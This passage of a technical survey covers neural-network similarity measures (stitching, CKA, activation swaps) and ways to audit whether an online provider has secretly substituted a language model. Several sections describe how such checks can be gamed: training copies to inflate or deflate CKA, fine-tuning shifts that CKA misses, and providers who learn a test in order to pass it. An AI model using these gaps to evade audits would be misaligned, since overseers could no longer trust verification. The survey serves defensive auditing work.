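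missing information = max(0, lowest loss of the joined model − loss of the reference).

The loss is the average cross-entropy. If the reference has a loss of 0.30 and the best joined model has a loss of 0.45, the candidate's representation lacks 0.15 units of information that the reference's readout could have used. If the joined model's loss is 0.30 or less, no such information is missing. The two models are functionally similar for the task only if none is missing whichever model is the reference.

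Testing the connection in only one direction is not enough. Consider two successive layers of one network. If the connector can reproduce the step between them, the earlier layer stitches perfectly into the later one. Stitching the later layer into the earlier one can still fail, because the step may have discarded information. The candidate with the dead unit has the same asymmetry, since a connector can drop a unit but cannot restore one.

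Almudévar and Ortega therefore calculate their accuracy ratio in both directions and use the lower one as the score. In their comparisons between layers, the two ratios were most often nearly equal but sometimes differed by a large amount.

The score also depends on how fine the task's distinctions are. CIFAR-100's 100 classes form 20 broader groups, and the same pairs of layers nearly always scored at least as high on the groups as on the classes. Stitching the models on a coarser task is therefore a poor choice for a user who cares about fine distinctions.

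Requiring the test to pass in both directions would not have separated the colour model from the shape model, since both joined models in that experiment were at least 99.9% accurate. This is consistent with the theory, because when colour and shape always match, each fully determines the answer and neither representation adds anything to the other. The difference between the models matters only for images where a digit is on the wrong background.

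### Images that one model cannot tell apart

Changing the images on which the connector learns can expose such a difference. Suppose the candidate recognises bananas by their yellow colour and the reference recognises them by their shape. The candidate then cannot distinguish many yellow images without a banana's shape from a banana, but the reference can. Athanasiadis and colleagues construct such images and train the connector on them.

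For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it in 200 steps until the candidate's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for the original. They train the connector on these constructed images, with the reference's outputs or activations as the target, and test the joined model on ordinary images. In the banana example, the connector receives nearly the same activations as for a real banana but learns to produce the reference's response to a shapeless yellow image, so it fails on real bananas. If both models rely on the same features, the constructed images should keep those features and the connector should still work.

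This does not help if the target is the right answer. The constructed image keeps the label "banana", so the connector learns much the same thing as before.

They also replaced accuracy with a stricter measure. If g and h are the class probabilities that the reference and the joined model give for an image, their agreement is

g·h / max(g·g, h·h).

The score equals 1 only when the two models' probabilities are identical. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71, although both models choose the same class.

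The main test resembled ReSi's shortcut test. The reference was a CIFAR-10 classifier, and one candidate had learned from images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. Without those pixels, that candidate did little better than chance. Ordinary stitching still gave high similarity scores in the deep layers for every training target. With the constructed images, agreement quickly fell to chance as more of the joined model's layers came from the candidate. It fell much less for a candidate that differed from the reference only in its random starting weights.

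In another test, the coloured pixels appeared in the images used to train the connector but not in those used to train either model. Ordinary connectors learned to use the pixels. Training connectors on constructed images instead greatly reduced this effect and often nearly eliminated it.

The method also changed an earlier conclusion about adversarial training, which trains a model on images with small changes designed to fool it, to make it more robust. Ordinary stitching had suggested that adversarially trained models are functionally similar to normally trained ones. The constructed images revealed differences between the two kinds of model, even when the test images were unaltered. Pairs of adversarially trained models were the most similar.

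Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true similarity of these models, so they judge the method by whether its results make sense. They tested only image classifiers. In one large vision transformer, the version of the method trained on the reference's outputs failed to show that a model matched itself. The method also takes a lot of computation, because 200 steps for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images adds up to 10 million image updates for every layer tested.

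### Swapping an internal variable between models

Stitching replaces all of a layer's activity. *Model Alignment Search* (Satchel Grant, 2025) instead replaces only the part that determines behaviour and checks whether the receiving model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Many of the experiments use a counting task. A network sees between 1 and 20 objects, then a signal, and must produce one response per object. Suppose model A has seen three objects and model B has seen seven. If the part copied from A into B holds the count, and B uses it in the same way, B should produce three responses instead of seven.

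For each model, the method learns a rotation Q that gathers the relevant information into the first few coordinates. Let a and b be the two models' activations, and let D be a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero. B's new activations are

b′ = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B b + D Q_A a].

From right to left, the formula rotates A's activations and takes the relevant coordinates, adds the remaining coordinates from B, and rotates the result back into B's space. B then continues its computation from b′. Training adjusts the rotations so that swaps work from A to B, from B to A, and between two inputs within each model. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted behaviour in the worst-performing direction.

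This test is stricter than stitching because the copied part must work alongside activity that B already has. In recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, Grant found that the copied part needed about four dimensions. A stitching connector worked almost perfectly with only two, because it replaces all of that activity and needs only one acceptable set of activations for each behaviour.

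The stricter test can reject models that behave alike. Grant compared recurrent networks with transformers that had learned the same counting task, all with accuracy above 99.99%. CKA and RSA gave hidden-layer scores that Grant considers potentially too high, while the swaps mostly failed. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recount the objects at every step instead of storing a running total, so changing one stored state doesn't change the count. The mechanisms do differ, but rejecting the match would be a mistake for a user who needs only the right number of responses.

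A perfect score doesn't guarantee matching answers either. In the example where the reference adds its two units and the candidate subtracts one from the other, a quarter turn between their activation spaces makes every swap succeed, so each model gives the answer the other would have given. But the two models still disagree half of the time when given the same input.

Grant also tested language models with 1.5 billion parameters, some trained further to be toxic and others to be non-toxic. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic model. But swaps between two non-toxic models did not seem to differ significantly from the mixed swaps. So comparing a candidate with a known toxic model might reveal toxicity, while comparing it with an approved non-toxic model might not.

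Researchers using this method must be able to overwrite activations in both models and must specify what behaviour each swap should produce. For each pair of language models, Grant built 10,000 swaps to learn and test the rotations. Comparing many models takes fewer learned maps than stitching does, because ten models need ten rotations instead of 90 one-way connectors, but the number is the same for a single pair. The method also can't guarantee that the copied part contains only activity that matters for behaviour.

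## Can a similarity score show that a served model has been replaced?

Customers who pay for a named language model through an online interface usually cannot see its activations, so they cannot calculate CKA, Procrustes distance or any other representational similarity score. An outside auditor has to compare outputs instead. The auditor can calculate a similarity score only if the provider cooperates or the auditor has the candidate's weights, and even then another test is usually better.

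An auditor could learn the width of a model's last hidden layer from its complete logits. If that layer has d units, the logits for each prompt are Wh, where W is the matrix of readout weights and h is a list of d activations. All the lists of logits therefore lie in the same d-dimensional subspace, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* explains that an auditor with enough of these lists can recover d and the subspace, because the singular values of the matrix they form drop sharply after the d-th. The subspace depends only on W, so it would not reveal a change confined to earlier layers. In any case, the paper found no well-known provider that returned all the log-probabilities.

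### What the tests try to disprove

Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the specified model gives response y to prompt x, and P_served(y | x) the same probability for the model behind the interface. The usual null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

P_served(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x from the auditor's source.

The auditor collects responses from both models and rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same if a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely if it were true. The significance level is the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts, often 5%. The power is the probability of detecting a real substitution, so a test with little power will pass almost any provider, including one that has replaced the model.

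Simple checks often fail to show whether a served model has been replaced. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared the outputs of several online services with those of local copies of two models on 100 prompts, always choosing the most probable token. No service's output matched the local output exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. When asked to identify themselves, the models revealed at most their family and developer, and they answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original.

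In the same paper, classifiers trained to tell text by 8-bit copies from text by the original models were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, no better than guessing, though earlier work had reached about 98% for text from entirely different models. Token probabilities were the most sensitive evidence, but they also varied with hardware and software, and using them requires a local copy of the specified model.

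### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test the null hypothesis with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For each prompt, they collect several responses from each model and count how many tokens two responses have in common at the same positions. If k(y, y′) is that count, then

MMD = average k within the reference's responses + average k within the served responses − 2 × average k between the two groups.

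Suppose every response is a single token. The reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the served model 60%, and both otherwise answer "no". Two reference responses agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two served responses agree with probability 0.52, and a reference response agrees with a served response with probability 0.56. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, compared with zero for identical models.

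The measured difference between the two groups of responses is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, even when the models are the same, so the auditor shuffles the responses between the groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the models are the same, the original difference should be similar to those from the shuffled groups.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

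Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine providers offered in the summer of 2024, each supposedly running one of four Llama models. They flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But its responses also seemed less varied than the reference's, which a different sampling setting could explain. The test can show that the outputs differ without showing that the provider has replaced the model.

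*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports weaker results for the same test. The test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the responses came from the 8-bit copy.

The rank-based uniformity test relies more heavily on a local copy of the reference model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one response per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from the local copy, then scores each response by how highly the reference ranks its tokens. If the models are the same, the provider's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. This avoids sending the provider the same prompt repeatedly but requires the reference's weights, which customers of closed models do not have.

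### Five questions with few possible answers

Short answers make a test cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a small set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and the options they choose most often differ from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each (250 requests) and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

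For each question j, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are the same. The next step combines the J p-values into

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)],

and the overall p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. This formula lets one revealing question decide the result. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the first four contribute zero, T is about 637 and the overall p-value is 0.0005.

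Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models from ten families, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They treated each model in turn as the claimed one, replaced it with each of the other 15, and ran 1,000 audits on each of the 240 ordered pairs. The mean p-value was well below 0.05 for every substitution, including those within a family. The hardest substitution to detect was Hunyuan's hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with a mean p-value of about 0.005. For the four claimed models they studied more closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

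The stored answers can also help identify which model the provider is using. In simulations, the model that best explained the responses was the correct one 98% of the time with five answers per question. When half of the requests went to another model, estimates of that share were typically off by six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200. These simulations assume that the substitute is one of the stored models and that the provider switches at random.

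*AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that use software tools. It records which tool a model picks in a set of standard situations. Its version of the MMD counts two choices as alike only if they are identical, so the result equals the sum of squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, as before.

### Honest providers do not all produce the same text

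Providers can change the output distribution without changing the model, for example by adjusting the temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. At temperature T, the provider raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, raising the temperature to 1.2 reduces "yes" to 76%.

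With 100 responses from each side, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so a test would rarely detect this change. With 10,000 from each side, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and a test would almost always reject the honest provider. More data therefore leads to more false accusations when the null hypothesis allows only one configuration.

System prompts, which are instructions that a provider adds before the customer's text, can have larger effects. Miao and colleagues tried 26 configuration changes without changing the model. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% when the system prompt asked for something like lowercase answers. The test compares behaviour, as Miao and colleagues stress, so it cannot show whether a new model or a new instruction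 caused the difference.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with coding agents, which read, edit and run code for a customer. They ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. All six existing tests gave false positives for some of these configurations. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test gave one in every audit where the provider had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

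Loosening the threshold does not solve this, because three honest configurations differed more from the default than three models with altered weights did. The altered models included an official 4-bit version and one modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Lu and colleagues found median differences from the default, in standardised units, of 4.6 to 13.5 for the honest configurations and 1.7 to 3.1 for the altered models. A threshold loose enough to pass every honest configuration caught none of the altered models. No threshold on the distance from a single reference could have separated the two groups, however accurately that distance was measured.

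The alternative is a composite null hypothesis, which covers a set C of permitted configurations:

there is some configuration c in C for which P_served(y | x) = P_c(y | x),

where P_c is the output distribution of the specified model in configuration c. The auditor tests every configuration and accuses the provider only if all of them fail. An honest provider is using one of them, and the test for that one fails at most 5% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate is also at most 5%. Gao and colleagues already used a small version of this, accepting a service that matched the Llama weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision.

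Permitting several configurations lowers a test's power, because a substitute needs to resemble only one of them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined providers that send a share of requests to another model. Adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test had no power when there were 16 to 19 permitted configurations and a substitute produced a tenth of the responses to 200 requests.

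### Looking for individual odd responses

*API-TAIL* proposes a test based on the idea that a new setting shifts all the responses a little, while partial substitution adds a few responses that the specified model would be very unlikely to write. It measures the surprise of a token as −log of its probability under the specified model. For a whole response,

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the total surprise.

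Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model produces a likely token with 90% probability and an unlikely one with 10%. A response then contains three unlikely tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.64, so z exceeds 3 only if a response contains at least eight.

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the batch's z-scores sum to about zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and then counts the responses with z above 3. The provider fails if this count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the model locally in every permitted configuration and takes the highest of the 95th percentiles.

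The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. When a substitute produced a tenth of the responses to 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. But the test had no power in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier Qwen release from the developer's own platform and the requests left sampling at the provider's defaults. Power was 69% when the same release came from another provider, and 42% when it came from the developer's platform with short responses and a fixed temperature. The auditor needs the specified model's weights, so the test does not work for closed models.

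The results also depend on which configurations the auditor permits. The model developer's own service passed only because the permitted configurations included settings that discourage repetition, which that service uses.

Lu and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence and require a single permitted configuration to account for all of them. Otherwise, a substitute could pass by matching one configuration in its choice of tools and another in its wording. They report that, in their own tests, false-alarm rates stayed within the limit in every setting, and a randomly chosen substitute looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service over 99% of the time, on average. To use the method, the auditor must know every permitted configuration in advance.

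Researchers disagree about which changes to a served model count as substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats an undisclosed 8-bit copy as a substitution, while *API-TAIL* and Lu and colleagues count some 8-bit services as honest. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity by its family and size alone, so even a 4-bit copy counts as the same model. Researchers cannot settle this with statistics, because the answer depends on what the provider promised.

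Zhang and colleagues' method requires the provider to participate. A trusted auditor trains a small add-on that makes each model use a secret set of words more often in the summaries of its reasoning, then checks the summaries for those words. This gives evidence about which model wrote the summary, but another model could have written the answer. In general, a provider who knows how a test works may find a way to pass it.

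### Checking activations for identical weights

Suppose the provider records activations and lets an auditor check them. If the provider claims to use exactly the published weights, each unit in the served model must correspond to the same unit in the reference. The auditor can therefore run the published model on the same text and compare the activations directly. The two sets should agree except for small numerical errors.

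Rotation-invariant scores are a poor choice here because they discard evidence. A copy with its hidden units in a different order gets a CKA of 1.00, although its weights are not the published ones. CKA also responds weakly to small errors. Suppose all the units have equal variance and the served activations differ from the reference's by random errors a tenth as large as the activations themselves. With many inputs, linear CKA is

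1 / (1 + 0.1²) = 0.99.

This looks like a near-perfect match, but in the 16-bit format that providers commonly use for activations, rounding a number once changes it by at most about 0.4%. Rounding errors accumulate over many layers, so the auditor has to measure how large they become when the model has not been replaced.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured this in *TOPLOC* and designed a check around it. After the prompt and after every 32 generated tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer and which units they belong to. The auditor runs the published model on the finished text and compares the values. Large activations are more reliable because rounding errors mostly affect small ones, particularly where nearly equal numbers cancel.

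A computer stores a floating-point number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

| What differs from the reference run | Exponents that differ, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | At most 20 |
| Software for one step of the calculation (attention) | At most 28 |
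| An added system prompt | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

A wide gap separates the honest runs from the others, and Ong and colleagues had no false positives or false negatives in their experiments. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations. The auditor can also process the whole text at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

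Near-copies that are hard to detect with output tests are also hard to detect here. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. They also acknowledge that the check shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. An honest provider fails the check if it uses an undisclosed system prompt, so the auditor needs to know the full prompt. The check would also reject the reordered copy, which a customer who cares only about behaviour might not mind.

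*DiFR* distinguishes tests of the output distribution from checks in which the provider and auditor share a random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Suppose a sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is below the model's probability of "yes", which is 0.80 for the reference model and 0.76 for the served model. With a shared seed, both models use the same draws, so their answers differ only when the number falls between 0.76 and 0.80, which happens 4% of the time. About 75 draws give a 95% chance of at least one difference. Without a shared seed, the auditor can compare only how often each model answers "yes", and would need about 2,800 answers from each for the same chance of detection at a 5% significance level. The shared seed is useful only if numerical errors rarely change the choices of a model that has not been replaced.

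Special hardware could confirm which weights a provider is using without comparing activations or text. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which software it is running. That software can check the hash of the weight files. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that this reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. But providers have to install the hardware and open their software to inspection, and customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

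### Shared origin is a different question

CKA is better suited to testing whether one model descends from another. A developer may suspect that a competitor has taken its model, trained it a little further and released it under a new name. The extra training changes the weights, so a hash or a direct comparison of activations would fail. *REEF* (2024) uses CKA as a fingerprint instead. It found scores above 0.95 between an original model and models derived from it, and low scores for unrelated models. Scores between corresponding layers of an original and its descendants averaged 0.993.

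*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) later reproduced the method with less clear-cut results. It tested 34 models, using the last-token activations from each of 200 prompts, and ranked the possible origins of each suspect model by CKA. The correct origin ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version, which its developer trained further to follow instructions, had a CKA of only 0.816 at the chosen layer, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have missed this relationship.

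A fixed cut-off can also let an unrelated model pass. For two unrelated layers with 4,096 equally active units, the earlier formula for random tables would give an ordinary CKA of 4,096/4,296, or 0.95, on 200 inputs. The low scores for unrelated models in *REEF* suggest that activity in real layers is far more concentrated, but an auditor should check this for the layer being tested, for example by shuffling the inputs.

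Even a correct finding that two models share an origin is weak evidence that they behave alike. A fingerprint of descent is useful because it survives further training, but that training may have changed the model's answers. For example, Qwen2.5-7B continues the text it receives, while its Instruct version is trained to follow instructions. Removing a model's refusals or training it to recommend a product also produces a descendant. A customer paying for the original would want to detect these changes, but a good test of descent should be unaffected by them.

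A low score is not evidence of different behaviour either. Two companies can independently train models that give the same answers to a customer's questions, and a test of descent should still report that neither model was derived from the other.

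## What does a high score say about a compressed or retrained copy?

An auditor who has both an approved model and an altered copy can compare their activations directly. But altered copies tend to score high regardless of how the alteration affected their answers, because most of them inherit their weights from the approved model or share an ancestor with it.

### Why copies start near the top of the scale

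The earlier calculation for a served model with small random errors in its activations extends to errors of any size. If the errors are ε times as large as the activations, unrelated to them, and spread over the layer's directions in the same proportions, then with many inputs

linear CKA = 1 / (1 + ε²).

| Size of the errors | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.990 |
| 20% | 0.962 |
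| 30% | 0.917 |

For small errors, the gap between CKA and 1 grows with the square of the error. The number of changed answers grows faster at first, and by Felicio's argument about KL divergence, it should roughly double when the errors double. If errors of 5% changed 2% of the answers, errors of 20% would change about 8%, and CKA would still be 0.96. That score would be very high for two separately trained models, but it could be poor for a copy.

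A copy's score means little until the auditor knows how far harmless changes of a similar size would move it. Restarting a model or running it on another processor changes its numbers slightly, and most users already accept the results. If compression moves CKA ten times as far from 1 as a restart does, then even a score of 0.99 shows that, by this measure, compression changed the model more than a restart would.

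*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) provides such a baseline for answers, though not for activations. It counts the decisions that change in two decision models, at 16, 8 and 4 bits, when only the serving software is restarted. For one model, a restart changed no decisions at 16 bits, 5 at 8 bits and up to 20 at 4 bits. Quantizing that model from 16 to 4 bits changed 139, so restart noise could amount to a seventh of the measured effect. The noise also varied enough that a single repeat could have given a misleading baseline. In one set of 4-bit runs, the second and third differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22.

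Random noise in the weights provides another baseline. Felicio found that compression methods moved the gap between the two leading tokens by 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as random noise that produced the same KL divergence. An auditor could add noise to the approved model's weights until its activations have moved as far as the copy's, then count the changed answers. This noise may not be harmless, but it shows the effect of an undirected change. If many more answers change in the copy than under the noise, the alteration probably affects directions that matter to the readout.

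### Quantization

Rounding weights produces errors closest to the random ones in the formula. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models kept their accuracy while many answers flipped between right and wrong, and that the flip rate depended strongly on the task. With one family of 8-bit and 4-bit methods, 12–30% of answers flipped on multi-step school mathematics problems, but only 2–4% on trivia questions. Larger models usually had fewer flips, though 3–8% of answers still flipped in 4-bit copies of a 70-billion-parameter model.

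Perplexity, another common test of compressed models, can hide changes just as accuracy can. It depends on the average log-probability a model gives to the actual next token in a text. If half of those log-probabilities rise by 0.1 and the other half fall by 0.1, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization seemed to add roughly symmetric noise of this kind. When human readers and GPT-4 assessed written conversations, the copies with many flips were significantly worse than the originals.

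Neither Dutta and colleagues nor Felicio compared activations, so their results don't show what CKA would have been for these copies. Rababah and colleagues compared the distribution of weights before and after quantization in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. For some of these weights, the KL divergence exceeded 5 at 3 bits but was about 0.75 at 2 bits. Yet the smallest model they tested answered 60% of science questions correctly at 3 bits and 54% at 2 bits, so KL divergence was higher where accuracy fell less. Cosine similarity between the original and quantized weights fell sharply only at 2 bits, which fits the accuracy results better.

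Rababah and colleagues' comparison with the original models needs care. The same model's perplexity rose from 8.16 to 10.23 at 8 bits, but only slightly further, to 10.50, in a 4-bit version. Rounding to 8 bits usually has little effect, so most of the first jump may come from running the original and the copies in different software. They also infer that 31.8% of decisions changed in one case, because both versions were right on the same 68.2% of questions, but this counts questions that both got wrong as changes. Given that overlap, the two versions' accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0% imply that about 15% of answers changed between right and wrong.

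*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* warns against changing the software and the precision together, because the two effects can cancel on some inputs and add up on others. An 8-bit model differed from the 16-bit version in the same software on 51 decisions, and from the 16-bit reference run, which used different software, on 47.

### Pruning and removing layers

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, often the smallest ones. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) pruned several image models and compared each with its unpruned version on 2,000 photographs. CKA often stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the weights removed, while accuracy often fell much more steeply, especially in vision transformers. An auditor who accepted any copy scoring above 0.8 would have accepted some models that had lost much of their accuracy.

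Sirikova and Chan also report that CKA and accuracy were strongly correlated. This is expected, since both fall as pruning removes more of the model, and the correlation doesn't identify a safe score. Accuracy may also understate how much pruning changes the model. When Dutta and colleagues pruned a language model, flips increased steadily while accuracy hardly changed. When they removed its last layers one by one, flips rose almost linearly.

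CKA does better at choosing which layers to remove. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) applies it to models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. The method runs only the intact model and compares the activations entering a block of layers with those leaving it. If CKA is close to 1, the block seems to do little and is a candidate for removal. These scores correlated at about 0.9 with the damage that removal caused. For a 48-layer network and 100 scenes, the method took less than one GPU hour, compared with about 33 for testing the removals directly.

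This is good evidence that CKA can rank possible changes within one model. But its predictions of the damage, which ranged from 0 to 1, were off by 0.12 on average. That is accurate enough to shortlist changes, but not to decide whether the shortened model still matches the original. CCA and cosine similarity also had correlations above 0.90, but their average errors were about 0.25.

### Distillation

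In *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022), Jung, Kim and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher and included the CKA between student and teacher in the training objective. The teachers were 12-layer BERT models fine-tuned on nine language tasks. Each student started from the first six layers of the same pretrained BERT.

| What the student learned from | Mean CKA with the teacher |
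|---|---|
| The task's labels only | 0.927 |
| Labels and the teacher's output probabilities | 0.934 |
| Labels and the teacher's hidden activations | 0.937 |
| Labels, output probabilities and CKA | 0.958 |

The student in the first row scored 0.927 without ever learning from the teacher. Ordinary distillation raised the score by only 0.007, to 0.934. Without this baseline, an auditor might credit distillation with similarity that came almost entirely from the shared starting weights, the shared task and the way the score was calculated.

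The way Jung and colleagues computed CKA probably raised all four scores. They used small batches (they trained with 32 texts at a time) and joined each text's activations, for up to 128 tokens, into one row of 98,304 numbers. For random tables with 32 rows of that length and activity spread equally over the columns, the earlier formula gives a chance score of 0.9997. Real activations are far more concentrated, so the bias would be smaller, but the scores still need to be compared with a shuffled baseline.

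The students trained on CKA generally reproduced the teacher's predictions more often, especially on small datasets, but a gap remained. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the teacher scored 55.5 and the CKA student scored 43.0. A student trained to copy the distances and angles between the teacher's activations scored 43.1.

### When training rewards the score

A high score is evidence of a match only if models that match get high scores more often than models that don't. If 90% of faithful copies and 10% of unfaithful ones score above 0.95 on CKA, a score above 0.95 multiplies the odds that a copy is faithful by nine. If the developer trains copies to maximise CKA, and 80% of unfaithful copies then score above 0.95 while the figure for faithful copies stays at 90%, the same score multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1.

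Rewarding a high CKA during training may also make some copies more faithful, as it seems to have done for Jung and colleagues' student models. But the score can no longer show whether it did, because training can raise CKA without producing the behaviour that usually comes with it. For example, Cloos and colleagues' artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 without carrying all the task information. Rewarding agreement between outputs is less of a problem, because the user wants that agreement and can use fresh inputs to test whether it extends beyond the training data.

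Training can also lower the score of a good copy. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), researchers stitched a trained network to itself with a linear connector that at first left the activations unchanged. They then trained the connector to reduce CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas separately trained networks of the same type, joined by connectors, averaged 0.92. Davari and colleagues likewise trained networks to produce chosen CKA maps. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a similarity measure was part of a copy's training.

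### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the task it teaches. For example, language models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have also given harmful answers to unrelated questions. A high similarity score on ordinary text would be reassuring only if such changes reliably lowered the score.

Scores for fine-tuned copies varied widely in the tests of shared origin, but those scores don't show how many answers changed. Ding and colleagues measured both similarity and answers for fine-tuned copies of BERT. However, they compared the copies with each other, not with the model before fine-tuning, and the task was narrow. Their result therefore can't show how CKA responds when narrow training changes a model's general behavior.

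CKA might miss fine-tuning that pushes a model towards harmful answers, because centring removes any constant shift. If the fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations for every request, CKA is still exactly 1.

If the vector appears for only some inputs, the score depends on how common they are. Let q be their share of the comparison inputs. Suppose the vector is as long as a typical activation vector and points in a direction the original model does not use, and that which inputs shift is unrelated to their other activations. If the original's variance is spread equally over D directions, then with many inputs

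linear CKA = 1 / √(1 + D q²(1 − q)²).

| Share of inputs that shift | Linear CKA, D = 50 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.998 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Testing only affected inputs is therefore no better at detecting the shift than testing almost none of them. CKA detects it best when half the sampled inputs are affected, but the auditor can arrange that only by guessing what fine-tuning changed. A simpler check is to subtract one table from the other, row by row. The units of a fine-tuned copy normally still correspond to those of the original, so the average difference would reveal the vector.

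### Unlearning and the retrained model

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, such as one person's records or all the images of one class. Researchers usually judge an unlearned copy by comparing it with a model retrained from scratch without those data. The retrained model is the reference, and the unlearned copy is the candidate.

Matching the retrained model's outputs may not be enough, because the forgotten information can survive in the hidden layers, where a simple classifier might recover it. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) therefore proposes comparing hidden layers through CKA as well. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, follow a similar approach. They calculate CKA with the retrained model twice, once on the forgotten class and once on the retained classes, and combine the two values as

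score = 2 × CKA_forgotten × CKA_retained / (CKA_forgotten + CKA_retained).

A score of 1 should mean that the encoder, the part of the network before the final classifier, represents both groups of images as the retrained model does. To justify CKA, Le and colleagues prove that rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA at 1, that mildly stretching individual units changes it only a little, and that two representations with the same Gram matrix score 1. They then argue that retrained models differ mainly in these ways, so chance differences from training have little effect on CKA.

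These proofs show that some harmless differences do not lower the score, so those differences won't cause a good model to be rejected. A claim that unlearning has worked needs a guarantee that a model which still recognises the class can't score high. None of the proofs provides that guarantee, and Le and colleagues' own results contradict it. In the table, DELETE is an earlier unlearning method, and POUR-D is the version of Le and colleagues' method that retrains the encoder.

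| Dataset and model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, retained classes | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95% | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, DELETE | 2.4% | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, POUR-D | 0.4% | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 92% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, DELETE | 8% | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100, POUR-D | 1% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

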